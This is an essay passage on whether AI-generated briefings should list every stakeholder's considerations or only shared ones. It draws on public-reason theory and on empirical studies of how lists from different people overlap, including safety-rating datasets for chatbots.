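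Convergence protects Servetus differently. Calvin's theology may give Calvin a reason for the burning, but Servetus has an excellent reason of his own to reject it, and his rejection is enough to defeat it.

If *R*ᵢ is the set of person *i*'s reasons, the two views admit these reasons into a justification:

$$\text{Consensus: } \bigcap_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{Convergence: } \bigcup_i R_i$$

These look like the intersection and union targets, but convergence still requires everyone to have sufficient reason to endorse the law. It therefore admits the union of people's reasons but requires unanimity on laws, so each reason it admits could give someone grounds for a veto.

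Suppose a Catholic congregation objects to closing the maternity ward because its members believe God called a religious order to found it. On the consensus view, this objection has no bearing on whether the closure is justified. It could block the closure on its own under the convergence view, which allows fewer decisions because it admits more reasons.

### Shareable, accessible and intelligible reasons

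Philosophers in this debate grade reasons by how widely other people must be able to endorse them. The table's definitions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the ward items are illustrations. Each grade also includes all the reasons in the rows above it.

| Grade | What every member of the public must be able to see | Ward items it adds | Nearest target list |
|---|---|---|---|
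| Shareable | The reason is good for everyone, by common standards | Travel time, safety, probably the interpreter | Intersection, based on acceptance |
| Accessible | The reason is good for the person who has it, by common standards | The midwives' jobs | Somewhere in between |
| Intelligible | The reason is good for the person who has it, by that person's own standards | The congregation's objection | Union |

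The interpreter belongs in the top row even though only one group named it, because whether a consideration is shareable depends on whether the groups accept it, not on how many named it. The consensus view therefore implies a longer list than the two items all five stakeholders named.

Accessibility doesn't correspond to any threshold rule. It excludes the congregation's reason because the standards for assessing that reason are theological, and it would exclude it even if four out of five stakeholders were Catholic. It admits the midwives' jobs even if only one midwife mentions them. A developer therefore couldn't reach this compromise between the two extremes by raising or lowering *k*.

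Kugelberg (2021) offers another compromise, counting a reason as public if it is accessible either by standards that everyone shares or by each citizen's own private standards. Suppose the finance officer cares about road closures because of lawsuits, the parents because of their children, and the congregation because of a religious duty to travellers. Road closures would qualify on this account even if these people had no standard in common.

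These theorists all ask what people would accept if they had better information and reasoned better, an approach they call *idealisation*. They don't rely on what people actually accept because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may withhold agreement out of obstinacy, selfishness, laziness or confusion. If a midwife didn't know that the other hospital has no interpreter, these theorists would ask what she would accept if she knew.

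Idealisation can go too far. Nicholas Wolterstorff finds it patronising, even disrespectful, to coerce people on the basis of what an improved version of them would accept. Christopher Eberle suspects that the improved versions reflect the theorists' own values, which would explain why largely secular theorists exclude religious reasons. A health board can avoid idealising the midwives by telling them about the interpreter and asking them again.

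### The main objection to each view

Critics of convergence say that it leaves almost no law justified, because in a large population somebody will have an intelligible reason against nearly anything, including the most basic functions of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful objection to public justification.

Gaus replies that people should compare a proposed rule with having no rule, rather than with their favourite rule. Suppose the board has no plan for moving women in labour when snow closes the road. The paramedics want to station an extra ambulance in the town. The finance officer would rather pay for women to spend their last week of pregnancy in a hostel near the larger hospital. Each side dislikes the other's plan but prefers it to no plan, so neither plan is defeated.

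This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. One person who prefers no plan to either of these would defeat both. The encyclopedia presents the reply as resting on the claim that *most* people prefer some rules to none, but the principle being defended requires everyone to have sufficient reason to accept the rules.

Convergence also faces an objection that resembles the worry about endless lists. Vallier says that Rawls, Eberle, Stephen Macedo and Quong all argue in one way or another that convergence creates informational problems, because so many private reasons enter the process. Vallier thinks private reasons are a benefit, and that theorists should rely less on everyone deliberating together and more on designing institutions. That is a reasonable answer for a legislature, but it doesn't help someone reading a list of forty items.

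The consensus view has the opposite problem, since it excludes reasons that matter deeply to some of the people a law binds. Religious critics say it requires believers to split their identity between faith and citizenship. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young object that it favours calm, logical and dispassionate speech, which may disadvantage some minorities. The woman in Moray reported that her friends had discussed timing their pregnancies for the summer. A strict gatekeeper might not have recorded this because it was a story rather than an argument. The shared reasons may also be too few to settle the question. All five stakeholders had only two items in common, and neither was cost.

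Rawls answers the religious critics with what he calls the *proviso*, which lets citizens bring religious or other comprehensive doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that they give proper political reasons in due course. He thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition, because their religious arguments supported basic constitutional values. In his view, an argument from a secular ideal of the good life, like an argument from scripture, is not a public reason. He also sees a benefit in people explaining their doctrines to one another. In a dispute over public funding for church schools, for example, these explanations can reassure each side that the other supports the constitution.

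The proviso makes the consensus view much less restrictive than its critics sometimes suggest. But it requires believers to translate their concerns into shared terms, and translations leave things out. In the Montfort case, the translation "bilingual services" left out the importance of having a French-speaking institution. An AI system could avoid this by stating the concern in both the group's own terms and shared ones.

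### Whether the arguments apply to advice

These theories are about justifying coercion, and an AI system that mentions an interpreter coerces nobody, so the consensus view's restrictions don't automatically apply to it. Rawls applies public reason to judges, government officials, and candidates for office and their campaign managers. He says it does not apply to civil society or to "media of any kind", and he agrees with those who want full and open discussion there. A chatbot that briefs a board member is more like a newspaper or a consultant than a supreme court, so citing Rawls to justify a short list of considerations goes against his own text.

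Some theorists extend public justification beyond coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* mentions the legal recognition of marriages and the spending of state lottery money, two acts of the state that seem to call for public justification although neither is obviously coercive. Gaus goes further and includes the moral demands that people make of one another. On his account, an AI that told the board it was morally obliged to keep the ward open might owe the board a justification that the board could accept, whereas an AI that only listed the considerations would not be making a moral demand.

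The main objection to convergence doesn't apply to a list of considerations either. It assumes that each reason is a potential veto, but listing a reason doesn't give it a veto. The board can read the congregation's objection and close the ward anyway. The objection to consensus still applies in full, because a group whose concern is left off the list goes unheard. The case for a broad list is therefore stronger when the question is what to mention than when it is what to enforce.

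However, if the board publishes the AI's answer as its official grounds for closing the ward, it is exercising public power, and the case for reasons that everyone could accept applies again. "God called the order here" belongs in a briefing about what people think, but it would be a poor official reason for the decision. If the board uses the same answer as both a briefing and its official grounds, it should say which considerations it relied on.

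Quong also objects that convergence allows insincerity, because citizens can offer others reasons that they don't themselves believe are good. An AI that surfaces every stakeholder's concern constantly offers such reasons. Rawls describes an honest way to do this, called *conjecture*, in which people argue from what they take to be someone else's beliefs while saying openly that they don't assert those beliefs themselves. An AI can avoid insincerity in the same way by attributing each concern ("the congregation believes that...").

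### When one person's complaint is enough

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory covers how people should treat one another generally, so it doesn't depend on coercion. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether someone could reasonably reject a principle depends on how their complaint against it compares with the complaints other people would have against the alternatives.

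Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time and does not add them up. In his best-known example, an accident has trapped Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's.

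On Scanlon's view of the ward case, a woman who can't describe her symptoms to her doctor has a more serious complaint than anyone who has to pay for parking. It makes no difference that eighty people mention parking and two mention the interpreter. The expected-loss rule also puts the interpreter first, but it could in principle put parking first if the charges affected enough people. Critics of Scanlon think that would be right, because many moderate harms can sometimes outweigh one grave harm. Scanlon lets numbers matter only in limited cases, such as when the competing complaints are equally serious.

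Reasonable rejection requires collecting complaints broadly, because nobody can find the most serious one without hearing them all. Most complaints have no lasting influence once they are found to be less serious than another. Scanlon also counts only *personal* reasons, which concern what it would be like for someone to live under the principle. The heritage group therefore can't reject the closure for the sake of the building itself, though a member could complain about losing a place that is important in her own life. The union target would include both kinds of reason.

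### Who decides what is reasonable

All these tests use the word "reasonable". If only people who agree with the board count as reasonable, including every reasonable person's considerations gives the same result as including only the shared ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four dispositions of Rawls's reasonable citizens. First, they offer justifications for their principles and abide by principles that others justify to them. Second, they recognise that people who reason well can still disagree. Third, they refuse to repress other reasonable views. Fourth, they rely on methods of reasoning that others can share or access. The heritage group could easily have all four dispositions. The congregation would have the first three, but whether it had the fourth would depend on how it argued.

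In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong defines reasonable people by their values, as those who share an ideal of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. He concludes that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. But the definition also excludes anyone who rejects the liberal ideal for other reasons. James Bohman and Marilyn Friedman object that standards of reasonableness privilege some people over others.

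In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that a political justification must be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, and that this requirement must itself be acceptable to them, or it fails its own test. But a closed sect could also pass if its members all agreed that only their own objections counted, so agreement within the chosen group can't show that it is the right group. Estlund accepts that someone must eventually claim that the test is correct, not just that the people it selects accept it.

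The word "reasonable" therefore moves much of the dispute from what belongs on the list to who decides. This is still some progress, because someone who states a test in advance and applies it to every question has less freedom to remove an inconvenient item than someone who judges each item as it arrives. The heritage group can read the test and point out that its objection meets it.

A gatekeeper can also judge the objection instead of the person. The Immanent Frame quotes Gaus and Vallier's conclusion that what matters is whether a reason, religious or secular, falls within the bounds of reasonable pluralism. For surfacing considerations, this seems better than excluding people, because a neo-Nazi who reports that the road floods every March may well be right. His claim that immigrants don't deserve a maternity ward fails Quong's test because it denies other people's equal standing.

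### Whether everyone is a stakeholder

The other way to control the list is to decide who counts as a stakeholder. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when AI systems are public-facing. They focus on people who influence AI systems without a direct contract, such as Hollywood writers who went on strike over threats to their jobs and Reddit moderators who protested against data deals with AI companies. Many other people contribute to these systems just by being online.

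Their question is about the AI system, though, whereas a list of considerations is about a decision. A chatbot's worldwide audience is irrelevant to most practical questions. Someone in Brazil whose posts helped train the chatbot may deserve a say in how the company uses them, but that doesn't give her a say in whether a town in Scotland keeps its maternity ward.

The distinction helps less with general questions, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether governments should slow down AI development, because these decisions could affect nearly everyone. The union of people's considerations may then be enormous and the intersection close to empty. AI developers who write rules for contested questions have to choose something in between.

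Being affected by a system is also a poor test, on its own, of who counts as a stakeholder. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* examines a widely used definition from Value-Sensitive Design, a method for building human values into technology. The definition includes anyone who uses a system or is affected by it, which in theory could mean everyone on the planet. But it excludes a legitimately elected legislator who will never use the system or feel its effects. The paper's example is an alien legislator elected by the people of Earth who lives several light years away.

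Researchers who use the method limit its breadth by choosing "key" stakeholders at their own discretion, so they are again deciding whose considerations to include. The paper considers one way to constrain that discretion, taken from critical race theory, by prioritising people whom society systematically marginalises. In the ward case, this would protect the minority-language speakers, but it would not settle how much their concern should count or who qualifies as marginalised.

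### Agreeing on what counts without agreeing on how much

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, two theorists of deliberative democracy, offer a way to bring the two rules closer together. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), they distinguish ordinary consensus from *meta-consensus*. People reach a normative meta-consensus when they recognise one another's values as legitimate, even though they rank them differently. They reach an epistemic meta-consensus when they agree on which disputed factual beliefs are credible, and a preference meta-consensus when they agree on the nature of the options, for example that they range from keeping the whole ward to closing it completely.

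Parents can accept that cost is a legitimate concern while giving it almost no weight. The finance officer can view the midwives' jobs the same way. If the board asks "Is this a legitimate thing for someone to care about here?", all five stakeholders may accept all six items. The list of shared considerations would then be the same as the list of everything they named.

This also shows that meta-consensus is close to Vallier's grade of intelligibility. A reason is intelligible when everyone can see it as a reason for the person who has it. It is much easier to accept that something is a reason for someone else than that it is a reason for oneself. The two rules still conflict if the board asks which considerations are decisive.

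Deliberation may produce meta-consensus, but a board can't assume it in advance. People may also grant legitimacy under pressure, or withhold it from a group they dislike. If the meta-consensus had to be unanimous, any one person could exclude the interpreter. A sensible rule would require anyone who wants to exclude an item to explain why it isn't a legitimate concern.

### How dissent improves what everyone knows

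The arguments so far concern what people owe one another. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argues that suppressing an opinion also deprives everyone else of knowledge. The opinion may be wholly or partly true. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, which is a reason for an AI to quote the heritage group rather than guess what it would say.

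Helen Longino argues more specifically in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that scientists rely on background assumptions to connect their data with their hypotheses, and that nobody notices an assumption when everyone in the field shares it. One of her examples is the interpretation of early stone tools. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution treated the stones as evidence of hunting, while others who gave a central role to women's gathering could treat the same stones as tools for preparing plants.

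On this account, the considerations everyone accepts may be the least examined. If the paramedics mean the ambulance when they talk about safety, they expose an assumption the others didn't know they were making. An AI that surfaced only shared considerations would keep the word "safety" and drop the disagreement that made it informative.

But Longino does not think dissent is useful merely because it exists. Her conditions for objectivity include public forums for criticism, shared standards for judging it, and a community that changes its beliefs in response. A list gives critics a forum but can't make the board respond to them. We need experiments, not philosophical arguments, to find out whether dissent improves real groups' decisions.

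### Concerns that go unheard

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) explains why some concerns are never listed. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Her main example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird* whose truthful testimony a white jury refuses to believe. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience because society has excluded those who have it from helping to develop such concepts. One of her examples is a woman who blamed herself for how she felt after her son's birth, until she heard other women discuss postnatal depression.

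Testimonial injustice is an argument against relying on the gatekeeper's impression of who is reasonable. A clerk might record the finance officer's estimate as a fact and the minority-language speakers' account as a complaint. The union rule helps because it includes an item even if only one person names it. It doesn't help if the clerk never records the item, or if the label "raised by one group" leads the board to discount something it could easily check.

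Hermeneutical injustice is harder to remedy because it affects both rules: people can't nominate a concern that nobody has words for. Before women had the concept of postnatal depression, even a survey of every stakeholder could have produced a union that omitted it. In Fricker's example, women found the concept by talking to one another. A board that wants to find such concerns would do better to let mothers talk together at length than to send a questionnaire to more of them.

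### False balance

The opposing worry is that listing every view makes weak ones look as good as strong ones, which journalists call *false balance*. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it, although the scientific evidence strongly favored the first view. The study did not measure how the coverage affected readers' beliefs.

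Some people exploit the habit of presenting both sides. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the tobacco industry worked with scientists to prolong a controversy about smoking after the evidence had settled it. A rule that admits every objection could guarantee such campaigns a place in every answer.

The worry is most serious for rival answers to the same factual question. If one scientist says that humans are warming the planet and another says they aren't, at least one is wrong, and presenting them as equals misinforms the reader. But considerations can usually all be true together. For example, the ward may cost too much, the road may close in winter, and the other hospital may lack an interpreter. Listing all three doesn't mislead readers about whether they are true, although a bare list can make them look equally important.

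The convergence view also doesn't require an answer to repeat falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a factual claim can't justify anything if evidence falsifies it, and convergence theorists accept this restriction too. Longino's demand for shared standards and responsiveness also counts against the tobacco industry's scientists, who kept repeating objections after others had answered them.

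A false claim can still give rise to a consideration that the answer should include. Suppose a rumour spreads that scans at the larger hospital cause miscarriages. The answer should tell the board that the claim is false, but that some women believe it and may therefore miss their appointments. Presenting the rumour as one view among several would be irresponsible, and leaving it out entirely would omit a risk the board needs to know about.

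## Studies that count what different people list

The union of people's lists is longer, and the intersection shorter, when they name fewer of the same things. Researchers have rarely measured this overlap for public decisions, but in several fields they have given several people the same task separately and compared the results. The tasks were listing objectives for a decision, finding faults in software, identifying themes in interviews, choosing what to include in a summary, and judging which documents are relevant or which chatbot replies are unsafe.

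### Objectives that people forget to name

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down their objectives for a decision. Each student then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives without a match were ones the student considered relevant but had failed to write down.

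| Decision | Students | Accepted and named | Accepted but not named | Share of accepted objectives named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44% |
| Choosing an MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 46% |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 46% |

The students in the internship group named fewer than half of the objectives they later accepted, even though they were looking for internships at the time, had a week to think, and could ask other people for ideas.

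The internship students rated the objectives they had forgotten almost as important as the ones they had named, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale. Among the executive students, 35% had not named the objective they later ranked first. They ranked the objectives a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones were originally their own.

Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that the students ticked objectives just to look thorough, because the students were anonymous and rated the forgotten objectives highly. The students also left about half of the master list unticked. When the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, its average rating was only 2.9.

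The exact share is less certain, because it depends on which items count as matches. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", so one forgotten concern could count twice. But some students matched items very generously. One claimed that "provides an enjoyable environment" covered "helps me make good networking contacts". Bond and colleagues think such matches made the students' own lists look more complete than they were.

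If the midwives in the ward case are anything like these students, the fact that they didn't mention the interpreter is weak evidence that they think it doesn't matter, because a board that counts nominations is partly measuring what people remember to list.

Better questions can help people list more of their objectives. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) argue that people miss objectives because they don't think broadly enough about the range of objectives or deeply enough within it. In three experiments, people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of categories or were told that important objectives were missing and that they should try harder. Showing them sample objectives helped less. A board could therefore ask "What about getting there? What about the staff?" without suggesting the answers.

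### Twelve executives and 39 objectives

The 2008 paper also describes a real case, in which Keeney began helping Seagate Software work out its objectives in 1995. A disc-drive manufacturer had formed the company by buying about a dozen smaller firms. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and society, and sent each a written list to correct. The merged list had 39 objectives in eight categories.

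The average executive had named 14 of the 39, or 36%. The two most common objectives, building integrated software and sustaining growth, were each named by nine executives. Three objectives, including being a good corporate citizen, were each named by only one. Bond and colleagues record who named what, so the average length of the two lists can be calculated for a smaller group drawn from the same 12 people.

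| Executives | Average length of union | Average length of intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 35.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 37.9 | less than 0.1 |
| 12 | 39 | 0 |

Here the union levels off. On average, the first three executives together supply 28 objectives, and the last three add about one between them. Only one executive named each of three objectives, so by the estimate from Ayed and colleagues, a thirteenth executive would add an expected 0.25 new objectives. It takes far fewer executives to empty the intersection than to fill the union. Keeping every objective named by more than half of the executives would hardly have helped, because only five of the 39 meet that threshold.

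No single objective appeared on all 12 executives' lists. However, when Keeney showed them the merged list of 39 objectives, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

This is the clearest measurement of the gap between nomination and acceptance, but the conditions favoured acceptance. The executives worked for the same company, and rejecting a colleague's objective in a meeting would have been awkward. They also approved the list as a whole, which is easier than agreeing that each objective could change a decision. The 39 objectives were fairly broad, and most had more detailed objectives under them. A finer count would have produced a longer combined list, which might have levelled off later.

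### Merging the objectives of opponents

Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt (1987), in *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives*, merged the objectives of nine organisations that were much less friendly with one another. West Germany was disputing nuclear power at the time, and the nine included the Catholic and Lutheran churches, the trade union federation, the industry association and a nature conservation society. The researchers interviewed leading representatives of each organisation and drew up a *value tree* for each, a hierarchy with general values at the top and specific criteria below. Each organisation could correct its tree before the researchers combined them.

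The combined tree had more than 100 items, as Renn (1986) reports in *Decision Making in Energy Policies with Conflicting Interests*. Keeney, Renn and colleagues describe how they built it in the project's German report, *Sozialverträglichkeit von Energieversorgungssystemen* ("The Social Compatibility of Energy Supply Systems"). They first chose eight main headings, such as health and safety, security of supply, and political effects. They then sorted the next level of the nine trees under these headings, which gave 85 criteria. They condensed these to between 20 and 30, then put the detail back underneath.

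The organisations agreed surprisingly well about the main headings. Keeney and colleagues suspect this was partly because everyone mentions the values that society expects them to mention. Under those headings, environmental groups had detailed the environmental and social effects, while the electricity companies had detailed the economics. The researchers compare merging the trees to sawing the main branch off each one and building a new tree from the branches. Counting shared headings would therefore have shown near-consensus, despite little overlap in the specific criteria.

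The long list stayed usable because it was arranged as a hierarchy, which let a reader start with eight headings and open only the branches that mattered, and because any organisation could give any item a weight of zero. According to Renn, all the organisations agreed to respect the others' values provided that the others accepted theirs. This agreement is close to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus, and it was easy to make because accepting an item didn't oblige an organisation to give it any weight.

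For the evaluation, the researchers regrouped the tree into nine criteria with up to ten sub-criteria each. Randomly chosen citizens, rather than the organisations that had supplied the list, then weighted these after learning about the energy options in four-day seminars.

The German report lists six deliberate omissions from the combined tree, so Renn's claim that the tree adopted every concern without compromise is slightly too generous. The researchers dropped modesty, humility and poverty, which the churches had named, as too specific to religious institutions to generalise. Some of the content survived, since the Lutherans had explained modesty partly as reverence for creation, and "reverence" appears in the tree under social effects. But the churches' own word, "modesty", disappeared, much as "bilingual services" had replaced the importance of a French-speaking hospital in the Montfort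 case.

The structure of the tree also favored some views over others. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that someone who values nature only as a resource for people sees little point in a separate heading for the environment, while someone who values nature for itself can't find their view if the environment appears only under health. The researchers sometimes listed the same effect in two places to satisfy both, accepting a long tree for the sake of completeness.

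### How many people it takes to find the faults

Software testers care about growth curves because every extra test costs money. In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed a model in which each user reveals any given fault with the same probability *p*. The share of faults found by *n* users is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for an item's chance of entering the union. With their average *p* of about 0.31, five users find about 85% of the faults, and many companies made five their standard number of test users.

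Syntagm's *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (2001) describes a study by Jared Spool and colleagues that did not fit this rule. Their 18 users found fewer than half of a website's predicted faults. For the model to hold, *p* would have to be below 0.04 for that site.

Using an average can also make the model overestimate how many faults users will find when some are obvious and others obscure. Suppose any one user has a 60% chance of finding each fault in one half and a 2% chance of finding each fault in the other. The average is 31%, but five users will find only about 54% of the faults, including nearly all of the obvious ones and about a tenth of the obscure ones. A board that heard the same three complaints from everyone might likewise wrongly conclude that its list was almost complete.

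The faults listed also depend on who writes them down. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 different faults. Of these, 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator. Because the tapes were the same, differences among the users can't explain the disagreement.

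Hertzum and Jacobsen later reviewed 11 studies of three common evaluation methods. They measured *any-two agreement*, which is the number of faults that both evaluators in a pair found divided by the number that either found, averaged over all pairs. It ranged from 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, and even experienced evaluators disagreed.

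The range is this wide partly because of how the researchers counted. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* looked at studies of this kind and found only one that defined when two descriptions refer to the same fault. In the others, someone, usually an author, decided which descriptions matched without describing the method. Every overlap figure for free-form lists therefore depends on how strictly someone split or merged the items, as it did in the ward case.

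### When interviews stop producing new themes

Researchers who interview people often stop when new interviews produce no new themes, a point they call *saturation*. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, measured when this happened in 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria who were at high risk of HIV. They kept a running count of codes, the labels analysts attach to themes, as they worked through the transcripts.

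| Interviews analysed | Codes so far | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Ghana) | 80 | 70% |
| 12 (Ghana) | 100 | 88% |
| 30 (Ghana) | 109 | 96% |
| 60 (30 Ghana, 30 Nigeria) | 114 | 100% |

Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample Sizes for Saturation in Qualitative Research*, reviewed 23 articles that had tested saturation with data or statistical models. Most studies that used real interviews reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews. Hennink and Kaiser add that this holds particularly for fairly uniform groups and narrow research questions.

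These results suggest that collecting a union is practical, since a dozen interviews are manageable. But the number needed depends on what the researchers want to know. In an earlier study with Marconi (2017), Hennink and Kaiser found the range of themes after nine interviews but needed 16 to 24 to understand them fully. An interviewer could hear "it's hard to get there" in the second interview and learn only in the fifteenth that some women would time a pregnancy to avoid the winter.

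Like the estimates of missing items, a flat curve also applies only to the population interviewed, so it provides almost no evidence about other groups. If the health board interviewed only parents who speak the majority language, it might hear nothing new by the eighth interview and still have missed the need for an interpreter.

The Nigerian interviews added only five codes, but this is weak evidence that the problem is small, because the women in both countries faced similar risks and answered the same questions. For this purpose, they were closer to one stakeholder group in two places than to two groups. Hagaman and Wutich (2017) compared four more varied sites in a cross-cultural study with 132 respondents. Finding the common themes within a fairly uniform site took 16 or fewer interviews, but reaching saturation on the themes that cut across all four sites took 20 to 40.

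The board would do better to track a separate curve for each group and check how many items each new group adds. In the German energy study, a twentieth interview with an electricity manager would probably have added fewer items than a first interview with the churches.

### Weighting items by the number of people who include them

People who summarise the same text also choose different things to include. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) used this disagreement to score summaries in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. In their *pyramid method*, several people summarise the same text, and an annotator breaks the summaries into content units, which are roughly the size of a clause or smaller. Each unit's weight is the number of people who included it. The result is usually shaped like a pyramid, with a few units at the top that nearly everyone included and many at the bottom that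 only one person did.

A new summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Here are the scores for five possible answers in the ward case, with the original five stakeholders' nominations as weights:

| Answer | Total weight | Highest possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time, safety | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
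| Travel time, safety, road closures | 13 | 13 | 1.00 |
| Travel time, safety, interpreter | 11 | 13 | 0.85 |
| Jobs, cost, interpreter | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| All six items | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |

This is an attractive compromise between the two rules. Every consideration that anyone named counts for something, and an answer loses a lot of credit for leaving out one that everyone named. It also avoids arguments over how many people must name a consideration before it counts.

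The original score does not penalise a short answer, as the first row shows. A later version compares each summary with an ideal summary of the average length people write. The five stakeholders name about three items each, so the two-item answer would score 10/13, or 0.77. But the method still gives the interpreter one fifth the weight of travel time. That weighting is sensible for a summary, which is meant to report a text's main points, but harder to defend in a briefing, where the reader may most need information that only one group has.

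The method also needs enough people to make the weights reliable. Nenkova and Passonneau thought that about five summaries were enough for stable scores. Van Halteren and Teufel (2003) were more pessimistic after collecting 50 summaries of one text. When they ranked summaries by their similarity to one randomly chosen summary and then to another, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.20. They estimated that a stable consensus summary would take at least 30 to 40 people, so even the shared part of a list is hard to identify from a few volunteers.

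### Whether the choice of rule changes the ranking

Ellen Voorhees directly tested the union and the intersection of people's judgments in a study of search engines, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Three assessors judged which documents were relevant to each of 49 topics from an annual US government evaluation of search systems. Depending on the pair, two assessors both called relevant between 42% and 49% of the documents that either of them did. All three called relevant 30% of the documents that at least one of them did.

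Voorhees then scored the competing systems against different answer keys. Some keys took each topic's judgements from one assessor chosen at random. Another key counted a document as relevant if any assessor did, and another only if all of them did. The systems' scores changed with the key, but their order hardly did. Among the keys with randomly chosen assessors, the average correlation between rankings was about 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The other two keys also produced very similar rankings.

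There are good reasons to doubt that this finding carries over to advice. If it did, a developer who only wanted to know which of two AI systems was better could use either rule. But Voorhees's assessors all did the same kind of job, and none of them represented a group with something to lose. Their disagreements probably had no consistent direction, so they tended to cancel out over 49 topics. Disagreements between stakeholder groups follow a pattern. For example, a system that regularly leaves out the concerns of minority-language speakers loses marks on every question that affects them under the union rule, but not under the intersection rule.

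The two-item and six-item answers to the health board swap ranks when the target changes, even on a single question. Voorhees's result is best read as evidence about random disagreement. Finding out whether it holds for stakeholders would require repeating her test with targets from groups that want different things.

### Safety ratings and the majority's blind spots

Companies that test chatbots often ask people whether a reply is unsafe and keep the majority's answer. With three or five raters per reply, they can't easily tell whether a rater who disagrees is careless or belongs to a group with a different view. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES* dataset to make that distinction possible. In one part, 123 US raters of various ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In the other, raters from the United States and India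 judged 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 ratings for each.

With that many raters, taking the union or the intersection of single ratings is almost useless. Suppose each of 123 people independently has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless reply, through a slip or an unusual reading. At least one will flag it 99.8% of the time, so the union would include nearly every reply. The intersection would include almost none, even of the dangerous replies, because one inattentive rater who fails to flag a reply is enough to keep it out.

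A majority rule avoids both problems but doesn't account for who is in the minority. If 20 of the 123 raters flag a reply, it counts as safe under the rule because only 16% flagged it, whoever they are. If those 20 are scattered across the sample, they may have little in common beyond caution. But if they are every South Asian rater in the sample, the reply probably contains something that the others didn't recognise.

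Groups do differ in such data. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters' judgements of 1,340 conversations. They found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, that they would have missed by analysing either category alone. The degree of harm in a conversation affected ratings in every ethnic group, but especially among Indigenous and South Asian raters. These raters would be the most likely to be overruled by a majority drawn mostly from other groups.

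Rastogi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to images in *Whose View of Safety?*, which introduces the *DIVE* dataset. They recruited raters by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and asked them about images that AI systems had generated from 1,000 prompts. They too found that demographic groups differed significantly in what they perceived as harmful, and that the differences depended on the kind of content.

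One remedy is to apply a threshold within each group, then take the union of the groups' lists. For example, a reply would be listed if most raters in any one group flagged it. This filters out isolated mistakes but keeps concerns that most of a group shares. It requires enough raters in each group, and someone has to choose the groups. If South Asian women are the ones who see a problem, counting all women together could hide it.

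### Rare items and important ones

The usability studies offer some evidence that important items are named by more people, but a list that left out the items few people name would still miss some important ones. Jacobsen and colleagues found that 41% of the severe faults were detected by all four evaluators, about twice the figure for faults in general. But 22% of the severe faults were detected by only one evaluator, and requiring all four to agree would have lost 59% of them.

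The evaluators also disagreed about severity. *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, which covers the same experiment, reports that each evaluator chose the ten most severe faults from the full set of 93. No fault appeared on all four lists. Because the evaluators all saw the same items, forgetting does not explain the disagreement.

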